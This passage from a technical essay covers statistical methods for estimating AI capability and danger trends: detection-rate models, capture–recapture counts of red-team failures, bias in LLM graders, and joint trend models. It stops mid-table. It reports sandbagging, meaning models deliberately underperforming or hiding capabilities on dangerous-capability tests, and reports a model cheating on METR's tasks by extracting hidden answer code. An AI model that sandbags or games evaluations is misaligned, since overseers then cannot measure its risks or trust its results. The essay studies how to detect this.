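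In their rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) agreed that surveyors should not ignore missed detections, but maintained that the data cannot show whether correcting for them has improved an estimate or made it worse.

Their objection is probably stronger for AI than for birds. A whole test suite may miss a capability that depends on one missing tool while detecting others every time, and the correction helps least when detectability varies this much. Differences in detectability usually make the corrected estimate of ψ too low, so if false alarms are rare, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. For a trend, the correction helps most when p changes by a similar proportion for all capabilities, as it might when testers receive a larger budget.

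### Danger as a level

An ability that grows by degrees is better described by its level than by whether it is present. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places danger on a single scale and models how far test estimates will lag behind the true level. The model is theoretical, was built for AI evaluations, and uses invented numbers. It assumes the tests give no false positives, so they may underestimate the danger but cannot overestimate it.

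Let y_t be the true danger level of the best system at time t. Tests aimed at levels above y_t fail automatically. Tests at lower levels succeed at a rate r(y), which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity and which measures how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test succeeds. For ŷ to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and y_t has to miss, and the probability of that is

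F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes exp[−k(y_t − x)]. The average shortfall of the estimate is then

(1 − exp(−k × y_t)) / k,

which approaches 1/k as the danger grows. With k equal to 2, the tests end up half a unit behind the truth on average, and with k equal to 0.5 they end up two units behind. A constant shortfall distorts the level but not the trend.

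In Bova and colleagues' first example, one block of tests evenly covers a scale from 0 to 10, and the danger threshold is 5. Their results correspond to the two values of k just given. If the danger rises by one unit per period, the better tests detect that it has crossed the threshold after an average of 0.5 periods and the weaker ones after 1.5, counting only the cases in which they detect it. By the time the danger reaches 10, the weaker tests still have just under a 10% chance of having missed the crossing.

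In the second example, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had yet built harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is now about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. For the weaker tests, the formula adds 0.5 × 1 for levels 5 to 6 and 0.1 × 4 for levels 6 to 10, which gives exp(−0.9) = 0.41. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of missing it exceeds 80% with either set of tests.

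Uneven coverage also distorts the trend. The next table shows the average reported danger, calculated with the formula, for three sets of tests. The first has a sensitivity of 2 at every level. The second has a sensitivity that drops from 2 to 0.1 at level 6, and the third has one that rises from 0.1 to 2 at the same level.

| True danger | Even tests | Tests thin out above 6 | Tests concentrated above 6 |
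|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

Where the tests become sparse, the reported danger rises by less than one unit as the true danger rises from 6 to 10, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau. Where the tests are concentrated at the top, the reported danger jumps by nearly six units as the true danger rises from 6 to 8. Neither the apparent plateau nor the apparent jump is caused by a change in the pace of AI progress.

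Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimated level and tests of more severe dangers. If all the tests are near the current level, the shortfall grows whenever the danger advances faster than expected, but tests only near a distant threshold would not show that systems are approaching it. They also expect competition between developers to reduce the time and money available for new tests, making testing less sensitive while the danger is rising.

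Nobody can yet determine r(y) from a real evaluation. Bova and colleagues considered tests by METR and by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Both report success rates on groups of tasks, but these rates do not show how often the tests would miss an ability the model has. METR expected its results for one of OpenAI's o1 models to be too low because it had little time to improve the software around the model. Real tests also produce false positives, and they may miss abilities more or less often as models improve. The 10% and 40% figures therefore illustrate how the mechanism works and are not estimates for any existing test suite.

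### Counting the failures nobody has found

Occupancy models start from a fixed list of capabilities, but red-teaming often has no such list. When two teams search separately, evaluators can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many ways of making the system misbehave both teams missed.

The method is called capture–recapture, after biologists who catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. If the first team finds n1 failures, the second finds n2, and n12 are common to both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

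N = n1 × n2 / n12.

Suppose two teams each find 20 failures, with 10 failures in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it has probably found about half of all failures, or 20 of about 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain undetected.

The simple formula is biased in small samples. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, use a version suited to searches where each side tries to find as much as it can, as red teams do. For the same numbers, it gives a total of 42 failures with a standard deviation of about 8, so the number of undiscovered failures could easily be close to zero or more than 20.

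The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams with similar training and tools tend to find the same failures. Suppose that there are again 40 failures, but 20 are easy, with an 80% chance that any given team finds them, and 20 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each team then finds 18 on average, 13 of which the other team also finds. The formula gives a total of 25. The teams know of 23 failures and would conclude that about two remain, when 17 do. A large overlap can mean that the search is nearly complete or that both teams miss the same failures. If the teams divide the work between them, the overlap is small and the estimated total is too high.

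Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same failure. Berenberg and Bagrow had this problem with written descriptions of causes and effects, and used software to merge descriptions with similar enough meanings. Counting two descriptions of one failure as separate findings in a red-team report shrinks the overlap and raises the estimated total.

A single team can make a similar estimate from how often it has seen each failure. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea from ecology to fuzzing, which automatically tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. It treats each input as an insect caught in a trap and each kind of program behaviour as a species, then uses the number of kinds seen only once or twice to estimate how many have not been seen.

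Two formulas express this. If n tests have produced f1 kinds of failure exactly once and f2 kinds exactly twice, then

Good–Turing: chance that the next test reveals a new kind = f1 / n

Chao: number of kinds not yet seen = f1² / (2 × f2).

Suppose that 1,000 attempts on an AI system reveal 30 kinds of failure, 12 of them once and six of them twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 1.2%, because if the testers had skipped one attempt at random, they would have had a 12 in 1,000 chance of missing a kind they found. Chao's formula estimates that at least 12 more kinds probably remain undetected. This is a minimum because any number of extremely rare failures could exist without appearing in the data.

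The Good–Turing formula can also be used when testers have found no failures, if they count every kind of behaviour and not only harmful ones. The chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability cannot exceed the chance that it reveals a new behaviour of any kind. Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical programs over the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimators' bias was reasonably low and shrank as testing continued, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

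These were ordinary programs, and software can record exactly which path an input takes through them. Kinds of behaviour in a language model have no such clear boundaries, so the estimate depends on how finely someone divides them. The 1.2% also applies only to further attempts of the same type, and an attacker with a different approach may find a new failure much sooner.

The raw number of failures is a poor measure of a trend because it grows with the number of attempts. Testers who make three times as many attempts on a new model will usually find more failures, even if the model is no worse. Ecologists can compare samples by coverage, which is 1 minus the chance that the next observation is something new. In the example, coverage is 98.8%. Comparing two models at equal coverage is fairer than comparing them after equal effort, as long as the testers searched both in the same way.

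### Systems that underperform on tests

The missed capabilities discussed so far have been accidents of testing. An AI system may also do worse on a test than it could because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Deliberate underperformance on a test of dangerous abilities is called sandbagging. Both lower the detection probability p in the occupancy model.

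Bova and colleagues treat this only theoretically, as one reason test sensitivity might fall at higher levels of danger. They add that training systems not to show visibly dangerous behaviour may leave systems with similar abilities that are harder to detect, so a test that once worked can lose its value. As evidence that underperformance can happen, they cite Apollo Research's experiments on leading models of 2024, which included cases of strategic underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. These experiments do not measure how much p falls in an ordinary evaluation.

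Even a moderate fall in p could hide a trend. Suppose that between two generations of a model the share of dangerous capabilities present rises from 60% to 90%, while p falls from 0.3 to 0.15 because the newer model holds back in half of the tests. Five tests per capability would find 50% of the listed capabilities in both generations. If the model holds back at random from test to test, the average number of successes per capability found drops from 1.8 to 1.3, and an occupancy model fitted to enough data would use this difference to recover the rise.

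The test data would not reveal the concealment if the newer model always concealed the same third of its capabilities and showed the rest as readily as before. The testers would again find 50% of the list, with 1.8 successes for each capability found, and all the data would match what they would expect from an unchanged model.

Evidence about p then has to come from outside the test results. One source is systems that are known to have a particular capability, for instance because their developers trained them to have it and conceal it. If testers who don't know what to look for find the capability in 6 of 20 such systems, p is about 30% for a whole round of testing, with a 95% interval from roughly 12% to 54%. This resembles the field test in which ecologists knew the true occupancy in advance. The estimate applies to ordinary systems only if a planted capability is about as hard to find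 as one that arose in normal training. p also has to be measured again when a new generation of models may be better at recognising tests.

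## Bias that comes from who measures and how

Testers partly determine whether a test finds a capability, how outputs are marked, and which results are published. Observer bias is a systematic difference in results caused by who or what is measuring. It distorts a trend if the observers change over time, or if they treat newer models differently from older ones.

### What automated graders prefer

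In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

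The preference weakened by only about 0.09 places when the graders saw who had written each answer, so it probably comes from style or other features of the text. The graders also ranked an answer 1.31 places better if it was twice as long, after allowing for the question, the grader and the model that wrote it. Longer answers may be better, but the doctors' review was unfinished, so there was no expert standard for checking this.

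Graders can also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements by having four families of models compare each other's answers in pairs. The table shows how often each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Wins with its own grader | Wins with the other three graders | Difference in points | Own grader's support for its family minus its support for the others |
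|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Comparing different graders on the same family's answers holds quality constant, and Qwen and Yi then show the same preference. The last column instead compares the families under a single grader, which mixes bias with quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so Qwen looks heavily biased in that column and Yi looks unbiased.

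Some of a grader's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may be uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders preferred their own wrong answers to better ones, then replaced those answers with other models' wrong answers. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout put the probability that its own wrong answer was better at 35.3% on average, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after subtracting the figure for other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings that the researchers re-examined lost statistical significance.

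Inconsistent grading could also explain part of the other two studies' results, because a grader that chooses partly at random moves every result towards the middle. Yi's grader gave its own family 49.7%, close to the 50% expected from random choices. Randomness is a poor explanation for the results of Gemma and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemma won less than half the time with the other graders and more than half with its own. The figures of Ansari and colleagues imply that the other graders placed Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, near the middle of the list, while Sol placed them at about 1.7.

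The order of the answers also matters. When Awuni and colleagues reversed it, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. A grader that picks its preferred answer with probability p, whatever the order, changes its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, which shows that its choices depended on position.

### What affects human raters

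Human raters differ in skill and strictness. A rater without laboratory experience may pass a fluent protocol that would fail in the lab, while a specialist may reject a workable one over a minor fault. Raters can also become less careful as they tire. If they always mark the old model's outputs first and the new model's last, any effect of fatigue will look like a difference between the models. Randomizing the order prevents this. Raters who know that an output comes from the newest model may also expect more of it and let that affect their marks.

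Differences in strictness matter most when there are few raters. Suppose experts' pass rates on the same outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of four experts then has a standard error of about 5 points from strictness alone, however many outputs they mark. If four different experts mark the next model, the estimated change has a standard error of about 7 points. If the same four mark both models and stay equally strict, most of that error cancels.

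Checks can identify careless raters. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (*Play Favorites*, 2025) included deliberately spoiled outputs and removed raters who repeatedly missed them. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three human raters, who had reported nearly the same confidence throughout, left no notes and agreed with the other two only slightly more often than chance.

### A regression for grader effects

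AISI has proposed estimating these differences in the same analysis as the models' performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduces the method, and Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the equations. Their examples add one influence at a time. Putting the main ones together for a pass-or-fail mark gives

log-odds of a pass = β0 + grader effect + model effect + grader–model interaction + β × length.

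The constant β0 sets the average. The grader effect measures the grader's leniency, and the model effect measures how well the judged model performs. The interaction is the extra leniency a grader shows towards a particular model, and β is the effect of length. β can differ between graders, and further terms can describe the question or the style of the output. For marks from 1 to 10, the right-hand side gives a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cutpoints divide that scale into the ten marks.

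In an invented example, an average grader passes 30% of an old model's outputs, which is a log-odds of −0.85. A new model's log-odds are 0.40 higher with the same grader, which raises the pass rate to 39%. If the new model is instead scored by a grader whose leniency adds 0.50 to the log-odds and whose bias towards its own model family adds another 0.30, the pass rate becomes 59%. An analyst who ignored the change of grader would report a rise of 29 percentage points instead of 9.

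Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. In one example, a researcher and an automated grader each mark the same 100 answers, with models A and B each answering the same 50 questions. A single regression shows that the grader gives lower marks than the researcher and that model A is better than model B. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

In another simulation, graders mostly agree about which answers are better but differ in how high they mark. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, is below zero, but it rises substantially when the researchers remove each grader's average leniency. Agreement statistics alone do not distinguish differences in leniency from random marking, which adjusting for leniency could not correct.

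Real data are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true effects. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore added human marks to the regression as a measure of quality:

grader's mark = leniency + slope × human mark + own-output bias + family bias + error.

Trained raters marked 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same models also graded them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their own answers higher than the human marks would predict, while Llama 3 8B marked its own lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, used a similar regression without human marks and found that models were modestly lenient toward models from their own family.

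#### Partial pooling

When each grader has marked only a few outputs, separate estimates of leniency are unreliable. A hierarchical model treats the graders of one type as draws from a common distribution, and the data determine how much they vary. It then draws each estimate towards the group's mean, which is called partial pooling. In the simplest case, the estimate keeps this fraction of a grader's observed difference from the mean:

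τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the standard deviation of true leniency between graders, σ is that of a single mark, and n is the number of marks.

Suppose that τ is 10 points and σ is 40, and that a rater's pass rate is 20 points above the group's. With ten marks, the model estimates an excess leniency of 7.7 points, because much of the difference could be due to chance. With 100 marks, it estimates 17.2 points. Pooling reduces error on average, but it will underestimate the leniency of a rater who really is unusually lenient and has marked few outputs. It also works poorly if the group contains very different kinds of raters, so Dubois and colleagues give human and automated graders separate means.

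The same approach applies to questions, subjects and repeated attempts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) warns that analyses which ignore these groupings overstate effects and produce overconfident conclusions. For example, if an AI model attempts ten questions 20 times each and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* post applies the method to GAIA, a benchmark for agents. AI models solved some GAIA tasks every time and others never, and a statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted the results better than one that did not. It also estimated that reasoning for longer improved the results of some AI models.

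### How a scoring rule changes the result

Observers who agree on what happened can still report different results if they score it differently. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon at a 50% success probability under three rules:

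| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's tasks, that gap equals over a year and a half of progress. The rule also determines how Sol compares with Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours according to The Decoder.

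Each rule has a different bias. Counting cheating as failure understates what Sol can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats exploiting a fault as evidence of ordinary programming skill, although the ability to find such faults may matter to someone assessing hacking risk. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

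METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. To estimate a trend, evaluators should apply one rule to every model, but the estimates will still drift if newer models cheat more often. Reporting all three results for each model would show how much of the trend depends on the rule.

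### Organisations as observers

Organisations choose their own tasks, software and time limits, and a single organisation's methods also change over time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. A developer testing its own system may know best how to bring out its abilities, but it also has a commercial interest in a high score for usefulness and a low one for danger.

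Selective publication can create bias even if every test is sound. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time and its developer runs five tests of 100 attempts each. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 15% on average. If it ran only one test of the previous, equally dangerous model and published the result, the published figures would fall by about 5 points on average. A commitment before testing to publish every result would prevent this. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell how selective the developer has been.

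External testing does not completely remove the developer's influence. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the review of the Sol post was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

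People who combine opinion polls have a similar problem, because some polling firms regularly report more support for a party than others do. Analysts call the difference a house effect and use the model

poll result = public support on that date + house effect + sampling error.

If one firm's polls are usually 3 points higher than other firms' polls from the same weeks, the analyst subtracts about 3 points from that firm's results. This keeps a change in which firms are polling from looking like a change in public opinion.

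The correction works for AI only where organisations' tests overlap. Suppose a developer reports a 30% success rate for its old model and an institute reports 45% for the new one. The 15-point rise could come from differences between the models or between the organisations' tests. If the institute also tests the old model and gets 38%, its tests give results 8 points higher than the developer's on the same model, and the new model is better than the old one by about 7 points. This assumes that the 8-point difference is the same for both models. Polls overlap because every firm measures the same public, whereas AI organisations often test different models on different tasks.

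### What overlapping assessments can identify

Overlapping measurements reveal differences between observers but not an error that they all share. If every organisation's results were 10 points too high, the differences between them would stay the same. Analysts usually set the average observer effect to zero, but this is a convention and does not make the average observer unbiased. Poll analysts can check the average against an election result. Most polls overstated Joe Biden's lead in the 2020 US presidential election, and comparing polling firms with one another could not have revealed that error.

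An error that all graders share also distorts the trend if it grows over time. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. If newer models write longer answers and every grader rewards length more than experts would, the panel's scores will show progress that experts would not see.

Adding similar graders does not help much either. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that graders' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two graders' errors is 0.5, nine graders provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

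### Whether experts supply the outside standard

Expert labels can reveal an error that all the automated graders share, as long as the experts agree on what counts as a success. Agreement can look better or worse depending on how researchers measure it. The three raters in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues gave identical marks 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. Most answers were good, so the raters would often have agreed by chance.

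Automated graders look more accurate when researchers drop the cases on which human raters disagree. Awuni and colleagues retained two human raters, who agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. The automated panel matched 57.1% of those shared verdicts, but only 38.0% of all 400 when the researchers counted the other 134 comparisons as ties.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks on which more than one rating is defensible, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic when the answer depends on its cultural context. The paper separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing raters to choose one answer when they consider several reasonable.

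Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are clearly harmful, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably count as either. Experts who must label every output harmful or harmless call 80% of the ambiguous ones harmful, so they report a rate of 36%. A grader that labels all the ambiguous outputs harmless would give a rate of 20%. Correcting the grader with the experts' labels would move its estimate towards 36%, although neither figure is wrong. If next year's experts call only 40% of the ambiguous outputs harmful, their rate will be 28%, and it will appear to have fallen by 8 percentage points even though the outputs haven't changed.

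Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, this would show that the harmful share is between 20% and 40%, depending on how evaluators treat the ambiguous outputs. Evaluators can then choose a rule, such as counting an output as harmful if at least half the experts consider that label reasonable, and apply it every year. The choice affects which grader looks best. In a test of five commercial models on toxic comments, the grader selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the researchers' method.

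Evaluators therefore have to state what they want to match. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) separates methods that compare an AI system with human readers from those that try to infer an unobserved correct answer. For some dangerous capabilities, a physical or technical result can settle the question, such as whether an exploit gives access to the target computer or whether a cell culture grows. Such results provide an outside standard for part of the scale, but experts still have to judge how much the success matters.

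### Blinding, crossed designs and duplicate ratings

Blinding hides from raters which system produced an output. In *LearnLM* (2024), researchers also hid the systems' identities while classifying experts' comments about AI tutors. Blinding stops raters from acting on a system's name, but the text may still reveal its source, as METR's maintainers could sometimes recognise AI-written code. Results from Ansari and colleagues suggest that hiding names from automated graders does very little to reduce bias. Using graders from several model families and comparing them on the same outputs helps more.

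In a fully crossed design, every rater marks outputs from every model, preferably the same outputs. Differences in strictness then affect all models equally, and the regression can estimate whether particular raters favour particular models. If full crossing costs too much, each rater can mark a different share of the outputs plus a common set. This set should include outputs from old and new models, because a grader's errors can change between model generations. In pairwise comparisons, each grader should also see every pair in both orders.

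A second rating of the same output by the same person shows how much that person's judgement varies, and a second rating by someone else also reflects differences between people. For a fixed number of labels, duplicating a few ratings reduces precision only slightly, but duplicating all of them reduces it more. With a true rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.48 between two ratings of the same output, 200 labels give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points when each goes to a different output, about 3.4 when 167 outputs are rated and 33 of them are repeated, and 3.9 when 100 outputs are each rated twice. These figures do not include differences in raters' average strictness, which require more raters to address.

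## One model with a shared hidden trend

Corrections for grading errors, missed capabilities and differences between observers each deal with one problem, often for one AI model at one date. A joint model combines these corrections by treating every automated score and expert study as an imperfect measurement of a single hidden trend, and estimating the trend and the measurement errors together. The approach comes from wildlife monitoring and general time-series statistics.

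Adjei, Mostert and colleagues (2023), in *The Point Process Framework for Integrated Modelling of Biodiversity Data*, give the general form, which in words is

likelihood = probability of the hidden trend × probability of dataset 1 given the trend × probability of dataset 2 given the trend × …

All the datasets share one description of the hidden quantity, but each has its own description of error. Adjei and colleagues use the framework to map species, with freshwater fish in Norwegian lakes as their example.

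### Building the model

For AI, let x(t) be the log-odds of the true rate for the leading model in quarter t. The hidden trend is

x(t) = x(t−1) + g + w(t),

where g is the average growth per quarter and w(t) is a random change that averages zero, so progress can speed up or slow down. An automated score, also in log-odds, measures

a(t) = x(t) + b(t) + error,

and its bias can drift:

b(t) = b(t−1) + d + v(t).

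Here d is steady drift and v(t) is random drift. An expert study measures

s(t) = x(t) + error.

At a true rate of 30%, the error in s(t) has a standard deviation of about 0.22 with 100 expert labels. With 10,000 automated results, the sampling error in a(t) is about 0.02. When successes are very rare, as in the laboratory trial with novices, modeling the count of successes directly is better than converting it to log-odds first.

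The equations need further terms if graders and experts differ in leniency, or if testers fail to bring out some of what a system can do. Each term requires its own kind of data:

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Starting bias, b(0) | An expert study and automated scores for the same AI model |
| Growth g and steady drift d | Expert studies of models from at least two dates |
| Size of the random drift v(t) | Expert studies at many dates, or a prior distribution |
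| Leniency of each observer | Several observers' marks on the same outputs |
| Share of capabilities missed | Repeated independent attempts, or systems with a known hidden capability |

The equation for s(t) also assumes that the experts and the automated test measure the same quantity. An uplift study measures something different, so it needs a more flexible equation, such as s(t) = c + k × x(t), where c and k are unknown. A single uplift study cannot determine both c and k, so it adds nothing to the estimate of the trend without outside knowledge of them.

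### Why automated scores cannot separate growth from drift

Automated scores depend only on the sum x(t) + b(t), which grows by an average of g + d per quarter. Lowering g and raising d by the same amount therefore doesn't change the predicted scores. In the following invented example, the automated score rises from 31% to 69% in two years, or by 0.2 in log-odds each quarter. The bias starts at 0.6 in every row.

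| Growth g | Drift d | True rate at the start | True rate after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

All three rows predict the same automated scores in every quarter. More tests would measure the rise of 0.2 more precisely but would not help distinguish the rows. The same problem affects the random changes, because the scores reveal only the combined variance of w(t) and v(t).

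### What two expert studies add

Suppose that experts label 100 outputs from the first model and 100 from the last, and find true rates of 20% and 35%. The true log-odds then rose by about 0.8 over eight quarters, which gives g = 0.1 and leaves d = 0.1. The standard error of g is about 0.04, so its 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.18. Drift could therefore account for between 10% and 90% of the rise in the automated score.

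When nothing is known about d in advance, the estimate of the overall rise comes from the experts alone. The automated scores do not make it more precise, but they help to show when the rise happened. If the drift was linear, the bias after one year was 1.0, halfway between 0.6 and 1.4. An automated score of 50% at that point would imply a true rate of 27%, and therefore steady growth. A score of 40% would imply a true rate of 20%, with all the growth in the second year.

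This reasoning fails if the drift was not linear. Suppose the true rate rose steadily, but the bias stayed at 0.6 for a year and then jumped to 1.4 when developers adopted a new training method. After one year, the true rate would be 27% and the automated score 40%. A model that assumes linear drift would wrongly estimate no growth in the first year. A third expert study at the midpoint could reveal the mistake, but probably not with only 100 labels.

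The error can be more serious after the last expert study, because the model then extends the drift with no new expert data to check it. In the same example, suppose the bias stays at 1.4 for a third year while the true rate rises from 35% to 45%. The linear model extrapolates the bias to 1.8 and estimates the true rate at 35%, so it misses the whole year's increase.

Steady drift can also be confused with a test that exaggerates progress. If a test's log-odds rise by 0.2 whenever the true log-odds rise by 0.1, its scores match those in the middle row of the table while growth is steady. Once growth stops, the test's scores would level off, and an analyst who had assumed steady drift would mistake this for a fall in the true rate.

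### How fitting works

If all the errors are roughly normal and the equations are linear, analysts can fit the model with a Kalman filter, which processes the data in date order. At each step it predicts the next values of x and b, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimates towards that measurement. How far it moves them depends on how uncertain the prediction was compared with the measurement.

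Suppose that the filter predicts a true rate of 27%, or −1.0 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.45. A new expert study finds 35%, or −0.6, with a standard error of 0.22. The study gets 81% of the weight, and the new estimate is 34%, or −0.7, with a standard error of 0.20. The many automated scores have already fixed the sum of the true log-odds x and the bias b, so the estimate of b falls by as much as the estimate of x rises. A second pass backwards in time then uses the new study to revise the estimates for earlier quarters.

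Between expert studies, the filter divides any unexpected change in the automated score between x and b, in proportion to the variances the analyst assumed for their random changes, w and v. If w has a standard deviation of 0.2 and v has one of 0.1, 80% of an unexpected jump counts as real growth and 20% as drift. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the split is even. Until experts test the new model, the estimated size of a sudden advance therefore depends largely on the assumed variances.

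For rare successes and other cases that do not fit the normal pattern, analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo. It generates thousands of possible histories of x and b, each appearing in proportion to how well it agrees with the data and the prior distributions. At each date, the middle of these histories is the estimated trend, and the range that contains 95% of them is the interval.

The next table shows the standard error of x(t) when two expert studies are done two years apart, under three assumptions: the drift is random, with no steady direction; the sampling error of the automated scores is negligible; and the analyst knows nothing about how smoothly the hidden trend moves. All the numbers are invented. Near a true rate of 30%, an error of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2 percentage points.

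| Date | Slow drift (0.05 a quarter), 100 labels per study | Fast drift (0.20 a quarter), 100 labels per study | Fast drift, 400 labels per study | Fast drift, 100 labels per study and a third study midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At either end study | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Midway between them | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| One year after the last | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With fast drift, the interval is narrow near the expert studies, wider between them and widest after the last one. If the estimate is 30% throughout, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 39% at either study, from 18% to 45% midway between them, and from 15% to 51% a year after the last one. Using four times as many labels in each study barely narrows the midway interval, because most of the uncertainty there comes from drift. A third study of 100 labels narrows it much more and requires far fewer extra labels.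 With slow drift, the interval has nearly the same width throughout, because each study also provides information about the bias at the other's date.

### Volunteers' sightings and a small bird survey

Ecologists have tested this kind of combination on real data. Giraud, Calenge and colleagues (2014), in *Capitalizing on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances*, combined volunteers' bird sightings with a professional survey in Aquitaine, from the same sources that Coron and colleagues later used. Their model for the expected number of sightings of species i at site j in dataset k is

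N_ij × P_ik × E_jk.

N is the number of birds, P is how readily the observers notice and report the species, and E is their effort at the site. The logarithm of this product is log N + log P + log E, so the bias adds to the quantity of interest, just as b(t) adds to x(t).

Volunteers' sightings alone have the same problem as automated scores alone. If one site has twice as many sightings of every species as another, it may have twice as many birds or twice as many birdwatchers. The professional survey removes the ambiguity because the analyst knows its relative effort at each site. The analyst can then estimate how each species' numbers vary between sites, but not the absolute numbers.

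This also requires P and E to be separate factors. Volunteers may visit some sites more than others and report some species more readily, but their preference among species must be the same at every site. Giraud and colleagues point out that a "site" can also be a date, so the model can estimate changes over time. Volunteers' total effort may then vary freely between dates, as long as their preferences stay constant.

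The gain in precision comes from having several species. In the simplest case, where every species is reported in the same proportion in both datasets, and with very many volunteer sightings, the estimate for one species at one site is

its share of the volunteers' sightings × the survey's total count of all species / the survey's effort.

Suppose the professionals count 200 birds at a site and only 10 belong to a certain species. That count of 10 has a relative error of about 32%. If the species makes up 6% of 20,000 volunteer sightings there, multiplying that share by the professionals' total gives an estimate of 12 birds, with a relative error of about 8%. With only one species, the share would always be 100%, and the volunteers' data would not improve the estimate.

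Biased data can therefore add precision under either of two assumptions. The joint model for AI assumes that the bias changes slowly or regularly over time. Giraud and colleagues let the volunteers' effort vary between sites but assume that it is the same for all species at a given site.

They tested the method on 34 species at 63 sites, using over 115,000 volunteer records and a professional survey that had counted about 9,500 birds of 13 species. A separate standardised survey of 24 of the sites served as the reference. The table gives the median correlation between each method's estimates and the reference.

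| Data used | Species in the professional survey | Species only volunteers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Professional survey alone | 0.27 | – |
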